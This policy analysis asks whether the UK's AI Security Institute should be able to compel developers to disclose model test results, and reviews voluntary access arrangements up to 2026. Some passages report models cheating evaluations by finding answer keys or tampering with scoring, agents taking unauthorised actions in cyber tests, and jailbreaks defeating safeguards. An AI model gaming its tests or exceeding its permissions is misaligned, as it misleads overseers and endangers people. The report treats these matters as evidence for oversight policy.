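# Whether the UK's AI Security Institute should have statutory powers to require developers to disclose model test results

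## The AI Security Institute and what a power to require test results would add

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. It works by agreement with developers. No Act of Parliament set it up, and no law obliges developers to give it their models or the results of their own tests. In September 2026 AISI disclosed that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had let no organisation outside the United States use its Mythos 5.1 model. By October AISI was again testing the newest systems, under agreements that The Indian Express described as voluntary in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Whether Parliament should replace these voluntary agreements with a legal duty,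 at least for test results, is a narrower question than whether Britain should regulate AI, and the answer depends a good deal on what the duty would cover.

### History, money and status

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which his government had launched that April. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was a command paper, a policy document that a minister lays before Parliament and that creates no legal powers or duties. The department gave the institute three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers "on a voluntary basis". It wrote that the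 institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the department said it would seek the same for the institute.

Because the institute rests on ministerial decisions alone, ministers can change it without legislation. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. He also told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". That instruction bound only the institute. Anyone can download and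 test an open-weight model, but AISI needs the developer's consent to do more with a closed model than an ordinary customer can. Kyle's statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), accordingly described the work as rooted in partnerships with the companies.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up the science and technology department and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A government press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specified that AISI would sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which is meant to use AI to transform public services and unlock growth. AISI's directors now have direct access to the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 the institute published the *Letter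 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which briefed him on the growing risks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money than any comparable body. Before the autumn of 2026, it put its funding at £66 million a financial year and its technical staff at more than 100. In October, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The industry had lobbied for an increase, according to the trade body techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Press totals for the earlier funding differ. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint in September 2026 gave £240 million for 2025, while a New York Times report in The Indian Express in May gave £360 million overall. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at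 roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026).

This money gives AISI no authority over developers. The columnist in Mint noted that AISI has no policing power and argued for giving it some, which ministers have so far not done. After a speech in October by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, criticised the plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. The latest policy statement is the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), of 30 November. In it Burnham asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he announces no power to compel either.

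### What an evaluation is, and who holds the result

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from roughly its first year of testing, describes several kinds of evaluation.

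The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions in a field such as virology or hacking. A second language model, which testers calibrate against human experts' marks, grades the answers using a rubric written by specialists. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a longer task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it has to find a piece of text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system, so success is easy to score. According to The Indian Express, one of AISI's agent tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In red teaming, human experts probe the model in an open-ended way, either working through the steps of a particular crime or pursuing a broad goal such as making a lot of money. In human uplift studies, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it with existing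 tools such as an internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution.

The institute expected a round of automated tests, with quality checks and a report, to take one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming to take several weeks. It also judged the science too new for an evaluation to certify a model as safe. Officials therefore have to weigh a result as evidence, and to do that they need to know how the testers produced it.

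Developers hold most of that evidence. They test their models repeatedly, including versions they never release, and at launch they publish a selection of the results in a system card, the document that describes a new model. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that outsiders could not verify them. Outside evaluators, some under contract and some not, hold a smaller share. They test models on terms agreed with the developer and keep their own records. AISI holds the results of its own tests. It sends findings to the company concerned and, The Indian Express reported, shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Because AISI already has its own results, a power to require test results would matter only for the developers' records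 and, if it were drafted to cover them, those of outside evaluators.

### Disclosure, model access, publication and blocking

Arguments about giving AISI more power often conflate four different things. Disclosure means a developer gives its own test results to AISI, which may keep them confidential. Model access means AISI's staff run their own tests on the model. Publication makes results available to everyone, including competitors and criminals. Blocking means a public authority can delay or forbid a release.

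AISI's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show the difference between a power to require test results and a power to block a launch. In a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister confirmed that AISI had tested the company's Mythos and Fable models before launch. The peer who had asked the question said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model regardless, and called for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. On the peer's account, AISI already had access and knew of the problem, so a duty to disclose test results would have changed nothing.

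Giving test results to AISI is separate from publishing them. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI their newest models before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models under test. AISI can thus have a model and its test results without the public learning even the model's name. A system card, by contrast, gives the public a few results chosen by the company, and AISI may receive no others.

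A law could require disclosure without giving AISI any other power. Suppose an Act's only operative clause required a developer that has tested a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks to send AISI the results, and the records needed to interpret them, within 14 days of a written request, and required AISI to keep them confidential. A company in San Francisco finishes such tests on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 April. If AISI writes on 3 March, the company must send its report, its logs and a description of the version it tested by 17 March. The company does not have to let AISI's staff use the model, and AISI cannot publish what it receives. If the report is alarming, AISI can warn ministers, the National Cyber Security Centre and the company itself, but the company can still release the model on 1 April.

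Even this limited clause would add to the voluntary arrangement. Developers currently decide which results AISI sees and can stop sharing them at any time. The clause would let AISI choose which results it receives, and a company that left out an awkward one would be breaking the law. The duty could extend to models that AISI never gets to test, including those a company uses only in-house. AISI could also get the results quickly because the documents already exist, whereas its own deepest tests take weeks that a launch schedule may not allow.

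A power to require test results would have two serious weaknesses. First, AISI would be reading a developer's account of its own tests. Without the model, AISI could check that account for gaps and inconsistencies but could not repeat the tests. Second, a company that never ran a test would have no results to disclose, so a duty that covers only existing results gives companies a reason, perhaps a slight one, to test less. Developers also have commercial reasons to test, but a legislator worried about this incentive would have to add a duty to test.

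The AI Security Institute (AISI) has never treated developers' results as a replacement for its own. In *Early lessons* it asked for a version of each model without the training that makes it refuse, for the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and for the means to train the model further. It also asked for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers and for their internal results, which it would use to calibrate its own. A statute can compel developers to hand over documents fairly easily, but frank conversation between engineers is harder to compel, and a developer that receives formal notices may route everything through its lawyers. How much AISI would lose that way is unclear, but the risk is greater with companies that already share more freely.

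### Why a bare score is not a usable result

METR, a Californian research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In some runs, a model may cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the scoring program. Testers can score those runs as failures or as successes, and this choice can greatly change the estimate.

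The spread is easier to understand with the method in view. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. Scoring a cheating run as a success instead of a failure raises the curve. Because the formula uses the logarithm of h, a modest shift in the curve multiplies h instead of adding a few hours to it. For instance, if β is 0.6 and the logarithms are natural, a rise in the success rate on ten-hour tasks from 50% to 80% moves h from 10 hours to about 100. The effect is worst at long time horizons, where METR has few tasks to constrain the curve.

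In that imagined case, an official who received only "10 hours" would picture a model that can do a long day's work, while one who received only "100 hours" would picture a model that can do two and a half working weeks' worth. Both figures would be true and would come from the same tests on the same model, so a developer required to report "the result" could send whichever it preferred and still comply with the letter of the duty.

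So the legal definition of a test result has to take in the information that gives the number its meaning:

- The model version. Developers test early versions, versions without safeguards and the version they intend to sell, and a reassuring result for one may say little about another.
- The settings, including the tools available to the model, the computing budget and the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so "10%" and "65%" can describe the same ability.
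- How hard the testers tried to draw the capability out. The AI Security Institute lists careful prompting, further training, breaking the safeguards and building supporting software among its own methods, and admits that it cannot claim to reach a model's ceiling. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, The Indian Express reported; a team that gave up after two would have recorded that the safeguards held.
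- The scoring method: who or what marked the answers, whether partial solutions earned credit, what counted as cheating, and which humans or earlier models served as the comparison. If the testers tuned their prompts on the same tasks that they then scored, the result will be too high.
- The failed runs, along with any that crashed or that the testers excluded, and the reasons for excluding them. Without these nobody can work out the denominator.

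Before AISI receives a model, it writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the general form of the claims it expects to make, so that nobody can choose the analysis after seeing the results. This practice would help with the last two items. If a developer has a similar plan, AISI could ask for it along with the result.

### The parts of an information power

An information power, a familiar tool in British statutes, lets a public authority serve a written notice requiring a person or company to supply specified information, with a penalty for not complying. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has one under the Online Safety Act 2023. A power over AI test results would need the same elements, and several are awkward to apply to AISI.

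Parliament would first have to decide who may issue a notice. AISI is a team inside a government office and has no separate legal existence, so Parliament could not give the power to AISI itself as things stand. It would more naturally give the power to a minister, and AISI's staff would prepare and send notices in that minister's name. This would put the power in the office that, since July 2026, has housed the taskforce promoting the use of AI. The alternatives are to make AISI a statutory body or to give the power to a regulator, and the British proposals differ on this.

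The Act would also have to specify who must disclose test results. It could define a "frontier developer" by the amount of computing used in training, which the AI Security Institute has used as a rough guide to which models deserve testing. The institute conceded that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk. A power limited to developers would also leave out the evaluators they engage, unless the Act covered records that a developer can obtain as well as those it holds. Most of the relevant companies have their headquarters abroad, so the Act would have to say what connection with Britain is enough to bring a company within its scope.

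The subjects a notice can cover also need limits. A demand for "all safety information" would swamp AISI and invite a legal challenge. A list of subjects that follows AISI's remit, such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and the ability to escape human control, would be easier to defend. The drafter must also decide whether a company has to supply only what it already has or can be made to produce something new. Writing a summary is a small burden, but an order to run a new evaluation comes close to a duty to test, which Parliament would want to authorise expressly.

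The Act could let AISI request test results whenever it chooses, or it could require developers to disclose them when certain events occur. To make a request, AISI must know that there is something to ask about, which is difficult when a company has not announced a model. An automatic duty avoids this problem. It might apply a fixed number of days before release, when a model passes the previous best on general tests, or after a major change such as a new set of tools. AISI has said that further testing would make sense at each of these points. Deadlines can be short where the matter is urgent. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, though a full set of test records would take longer to assemble than a first report of an attack.

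The penalty has to cover failing to answer, answering late and answering falsely. A fixed fine would be a minor expense for the largest developers, so a drafter would probably set the maximum as a share of worldwide turnover. Knowingly giving false answers and destroying records are more serious, and Parliament could make them criminal offences. The threat of prosecution would partly make up for AISI's inability to repeat the tests, because it would give the person who signs the answer a personal reason not to distort the results.

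Last, the Act must say where the information may go. Test records can contain trade secrets and, in the worst cases, working instructions for causing harm. AISI says it already restricts access to named lists of people and uses code names for companies and for each pre-release exercise, but these are internal rules that it could change. A statute could name the bodies that may receive the material, such as the intelligence agencies or a foreign counterpart, and make any other disclosure an offence. It would also have to deal with freedom of information requests, which can be made to government offices. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts material whose disclosure another statute prohibits, so a confidentiality clause in the new Act could exempt developers' records. If the clause were too broad, it would stop AISI from warning the public about a danger it had found in the records.

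## What developers shared voluntarily, 2023 to mid-2026

### The undertakings of 2023

Developers first promised to show the British government their unreleased models in 2023, before AISI existed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street that May and persuaded each of them to let a new government taskforce test their company's latest models before launch. About three weeks later he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". Officials had agreed that wording with the companies, but not what it meant in practice.

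The officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, which would have let them examine a model from the inside. The companies refused, because the weights are effectively the product and giving them to one government would have invited the same demand from others. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They still worried that a company hosting the model on its own computers could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. Under a compromise described by TIME, the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would type nothing classified into the models. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers asked about a harmless one that required the same laboratory skills.

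At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The government then told the Commons that it had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment" (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023, a debate republished on the Parallel Parliament website).

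The participants had agreed to a weaker text, UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair. In it, ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), ten countries and the European Union recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, but no company undertook to hand over a model. The governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for most of the listed companies meant the United States. A country where a model was only on sale could expect to hear the outcome where sharing it was safe and appropriate. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both welcomed the new institute in UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), but neither mentioned giving it models.

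On the day of the announcement, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Ministers still cited it when MPs asked about legislation. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a Commons committee that there would be no AI Bill that session and listed the testing agreement among the things the government had done instead.

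### The access dispute of 2024

In the spring of 2024 Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) reported that this was true of the latest models from three of the four major developers. It listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had promised access. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, which it had failed to obtain, and whether any developer had declined to make changes it requested. If a company had refused access, the committee wanted ministers to name it and publish its reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not reply when the magazine asked whether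 AISI had tested all the promised models.

The claim that three of the four developers had not cooperated by spring 2024 is plausible but not well established. The Ada Lovelace Institute took it from press reports, and the committee was responding to Politico and wrote "if true", so neither independently confirms it. TIME later counted at least three frontier models that AISI had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, and the other two came out after the dispute had become public. This timing is consistent with only one developer having cooperated by the spring.

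It is harder to establish whether any company broke a promise. The committee described a refusal as a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but the companies had signed nothing there that obliged them to provide a model. Their clearest commitment was to give "early or priority access", made in June 2023 with no published terms. A company could have claimed to meet it by offering access two days before launch, or only to a version already released to customers.

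The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 10 January 2025, more than a year after the summit, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). AISI was still negotiating access agreements for testing models before and after release, according to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

### How far access grew

AISI reported in November 2024 that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year. Narayan told the UK Parliament that the total was over 30 by October 2025. He gave the same total in parliamentary answers in April 2026, so he was probably repeating an old figure. The total is a poor measure of what developers shared because it includes models that AISI tested after release, when it may have needed only a customer account.

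There is better evidence that access became deeper. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing tools and details of their safeguards that they do not make public. One jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) found in this work, which the institute did with its American counterpart, was so serious that Anthropic redesigned its whole system of safeguards instead of patching it, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic concluded that government testers find subtler flaws when they have deeper access. A law that only required Anthropic to disclose its own test results would not have uncovered this jailbreak, because the company did not know about it.

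The written agreements contain little detail. Under the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the fullest statement of the company's terms, Google DeepMind gives AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchanges technical information on their capabilities and on emerging risks. The memorandum is not legally binding and lasts 36 months. It sets no minimum period for testing before a launch and does not list the model versions AISI should receive. It also leaves unclear whether AISI may test a model that the company uses only internally, and whether "information exchange" includes the company's own test records. Narayan told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that the government had published similar memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reported that Microsoft had also agreed to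 share models before deployment.

Ministers will not say which models AISI has received under these agreements. In January 2026, Narayan refused to say which it had received from xAI and Meta, which had both joined the Bletchley statement, or from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers also keep secret how long each test lasted and any refusals by developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company cooperates fully or sends its model just before launch.

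The government has also said little about what happens if a company breaks a voluntary commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on assessing and managing the risks of their models. When an MP asked a year later whether the government would take up Google's compliance, the minister answered that it expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussion with all the major developers (Clark (2025), in *Google*).

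### What system cards add

System cards give outsiders their best view of individual tests. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that AISI had run the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Anthropic also reported five cyber evaluations of its own and concluded that the model was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5.

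The cards also describe tests that AISI could not run itself. For its *GPT-5.5* card, OpenAI took conversations typical of those its customers had been having with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. This gives an estimate of how often the model will produce forbidden material in ordinary use. AISI has no comparable store of conversations. OpenAI also attributed one score in the card to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check it without the transcripts. A power to require test results would be most useful for evidence of this kind, which only the developer can produce and which it publishes only in summary.

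### The promise to legislate

During the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. At first, its plans for AISI went well beyond the voluntary system. The AI Safety Institute wrote that November that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, and called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. Wiggin noted that the government repeated the plan in its January 2025 response, but presented the new status as a way to strengthen AISI's leadership of voluntary collaboration. A ministerial statement on 3 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), again promised binding requirements and a stronger role for the institute.

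Over the following year the government's answers changed. In March 2025 an MP asked about the merits of giving AISI regulatory powers, including over safety testing. According to the UK Parliament record, Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied that the government was clear in its ambition to legislate and would hold a public consultation. On 8 July, asked about compulsory testing before release, she told the UK Parliament that the government "will bring forward AI legislation". Two days later an MP asked Kyle, her superior, whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark answered for him on 18 July and did not mention a bill. She wrote that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing expert regulators.

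That became the standard reply. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave it in the Lords in October 2025, when a peer asked about binding functions for AISI. Narayan gave it in April 2026 when asked about independent safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, and in May he again listed regulation at the point of use among the government's main measures, according to the UK Parliament record.

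Under regulation at the point of use, the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices, the financial regulator oversees AI in banks, and so on. This is a reasonable way to deal with a faulty diagnostic tool, but it does not help much with an unreleased general-purpose model, which has no particular use and therefore no particular regulator. The ministers' wording allows for such exceptions, since they referred only to "most" systems or the "vast majority". They stopped repeating the government's promise about the few most powerful systems, but none of them announced that the government had abandoned it.

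### Narayan's defence of the voluntary system

Narayan set out the reasoning behind the government's position on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, had put it to him that AISI could not force companies to hand over models and therefore was not testing them, which left Britain relying on the "good graces of the Americans". The second half of this was wrong, as Narayan pointed out. He then made an argument in three steps:

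1. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States gets models before release because a statute requires it.
2. Britain is the only country outside the United States that gets them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it does so because the state has built up expertise, even though none of the three is incorporated or trains its models in Britain.
3. Anyone proposing a different mechanism therefore has to show that it would preserve this access.

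He told the committee that putting the arrangement on a statutory footing might at some point be "a helpful improvement". In August, eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that he was still declining to rule out legislation.

His first step holds, and he could have strengthened it by noting that the American arrangement is voluntary too. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described agreements that extended voluntary testing to every major American developer. But governments have hardly tried to obtain models by statute, so the fact that none has done so does not show that a statute would fail. The point also concerns access to models, so it has no bearing on a duty to disclose results, which would be a much smaller burden on a company.

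The second step makes a claim about what Britain has and another about why it has it. When Maynard asked whether AISI had seen all the models or only some, Narayan said that it had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from the three companies, though he could not speak for the first generation. Maynard did not dispute this. The second claim, that expertise is the reason, is less secure. The companies made their original promise in May 2023 because a prime minister asked them to. The taskforce was then a month old and had no record of testing, so its expertise cannot have been the reason. Expertise does help to explain why the companies later gave more, since AISI was finding flaws that they wanted to fix.

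British access to models also depends on American policy. Earlier in the session, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan did not dispute this and later called Britain's ability to get models for evaluation "very tenuous".

### The two shortcomings Maynard raised

Maynard argued that even the access Britain had was inadequate, and gave two examples.

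AISI tested GPT-5.5's abilities and developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version held up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave the same account. A statute could not have prevented the configuration problem, but an information power would have let AISI require OpenAI to share its own tests of the final safeguards. Those would have been second-best evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

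The second example concerned Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic had published a month earlier. Maynard said that AISI's testing had produced only interim results from a compressed window. This example is less certain than the GPT-5.5 case. Narayan denied that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the published cards, and offered the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations". He did not say how long AISI had had, or whether its results were final. Both men could be right, since AISI can run every kind of test on its list without finishing any of them properly. A short window would mainly limit the expert red teaming, which takes several weeks. The voluntary agreements do not prevent this, because the developer sets the launch date.

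Maynard's last point was that Britain could not stop a dangerous model from being released. Narayan agreed, and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models that anyone can download either, so it had to become more resilient. This is a serious objection to relying on a power to block releases, but a weak one to a duty of disclosure, which is meant to help officials learn what the country needs to be resilient against.

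### Would a duty damage cooperation?

Narayan's third step is a fair test, but it depends on what the voluntary system would otherwise deliver. He treated pre-release access as something Britain already had and might lose by passing a statute. Two months later, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A statute should therefore be compared with voluntary access that companies can withdraw.

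There are still good reasons to worry that statutory powers would reduce cooperation. TIME reported that after the 2023 argument over model weights, officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. The deep access of 2025 consisted largely of things that would be hard to obtain through a statutory notice, such as unpublished tools and help from company engineers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

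That warning is about AISI's role, not legislation in general. The same think tank favoured a narrow bill on frontier AI that would leave details such as model access and reporting formats to competent authorities. In 2024, AISI itself expected a statutory footing to help developers by clarifying how they should work with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that drug companies help their regulators design the standards for clinical trials and are also legally bound to meet them.

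Relying on goodwill also gives AISI a reason to go easy on the companies it tests, because it could lose access by offending them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

Britain has never imposed such a duty, so the risk that companies would retaliate by withholding their models from AISI is a matter of judgement. It probably depends on how much the duty demands. If Parliament required only the results of tests that companies had already run, and left AISI's own testing to agreement, a company that withheld its models would lose free, expert testing for flaws and would still have to submit its results. Companies would have much more reason to resist an order to hand over weights or delay a launch, and they have already refused once to hand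 over weights.

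## The models withheld from British testers in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for sensitive cyber and biology research, to approved partners in the United States. AISI had not tested it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI, and in October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials.

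### What is confirmed and what is not

Anthropic announced that only American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the American government to widen access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the restriction in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee. In the same letter he wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson had already confirmed on the record that AISI tested the OpenAI model, which it did at about the time it lost access to Anthropic's.

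Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting. He did not mention Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's reason for leaving AISI out is less clear. Ticong reported that unnamed people had told the Financial Times that the company declined to submit Mythos 5.1. The restriction to American users cannot be the whole reason, because AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations in August, after AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests. But the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got Mythos 5.1, so a general pause does not explain AISI's exclusion either.

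Politico gave another explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico traced the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and, CNA noted, relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior American official. On 25 September an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried. The British government itself said only that AISI continued to work closely with the American government and both companies.

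The senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with AISI's test of Astra, unless American testers had finished with Astra before AISI began. If they had, the policy was for Americans to review each model first, and Britain risked a delay. Infosecurity Magazine later described a block on all testing bodies outside the United States, which goes further than Politico's report.

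The evidence for the reversal is similar. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), The Telegraph reported it on 11 October, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. On 12 October, Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that he said the government had been working for weeks "to retain access" to models before release.

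His announcement is good evidence that AISI was testing new American models by 12 October, but weaker evidence that the earlier problem was over, because Gemini is Google's model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list all the models under test, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

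### If Anthropic had complied with a British power

Suppose that by summer 2026 Parliament had given AISI either the power to require a developer's own test results or the power to require the model for testing. Suppose also that Anthropic complied and the US government did not object.

The power to require test results would have given AISI the records behind figures that Anthropic had partly published. The company reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of its own cyber tests, and Mythos 5 had taken 17 of them. The percentages presumably differ so much because the tests measured different things. With Anthropic's scenarios, scoring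 rules and transcripts, AISI could have worked out how the company's 80% for Mythos 5 related to its own findings, and so understood much better what 30% meant for the new model.

With access to the model itself, AISI could have put Mythos 5.1 through the same cyber tests as Mythos 5 and compared the two directly. It could also have looked for flaws that Anthropic had missed, in time for the company to fix them before launch.

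Ticong reported that Fable 5.1, the generally available version, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos permits. AISI's staff could in principle test Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers after launch, but it would be only a partial substitute. The blocks cover the abilities that AISI most wants to measure, so testers would have to break the safeguards first. If they failed, they would learn something about the safeguards but little about the underlying model.

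### If Washington had objected

The White House objection that Politico reported in September was a request. Anthropic had no legal duty to AISI, so it had good reason to follow the wishes of the government that regulates it. A British statute would have changed that choice, because Anthropic could have told the White House that the law required it to answer AISI. How much this would have helped depends on what the White House could do to a company that ignored its request.

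On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order used export-control law to require a licence for exporting or transferring the models, according to the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access*. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone. The department later lifted the controls.

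Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. The White House had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed. By August, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources were saying that the administration decided who could use the two companies' most advanced models, although the White House called participation voluntary. Given that history, a company might well treat a White House request as an order, even if a British statute conflicted with it.

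If Washington had issued an actual order like the one in June, a British power to require the model would almost certainly have failed. AISI's British staff would have counted as foreign nationals even if they had tested the model in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic would have faced contradictory legal duties and would probably have obeyed the United States, where it has its headquarters.

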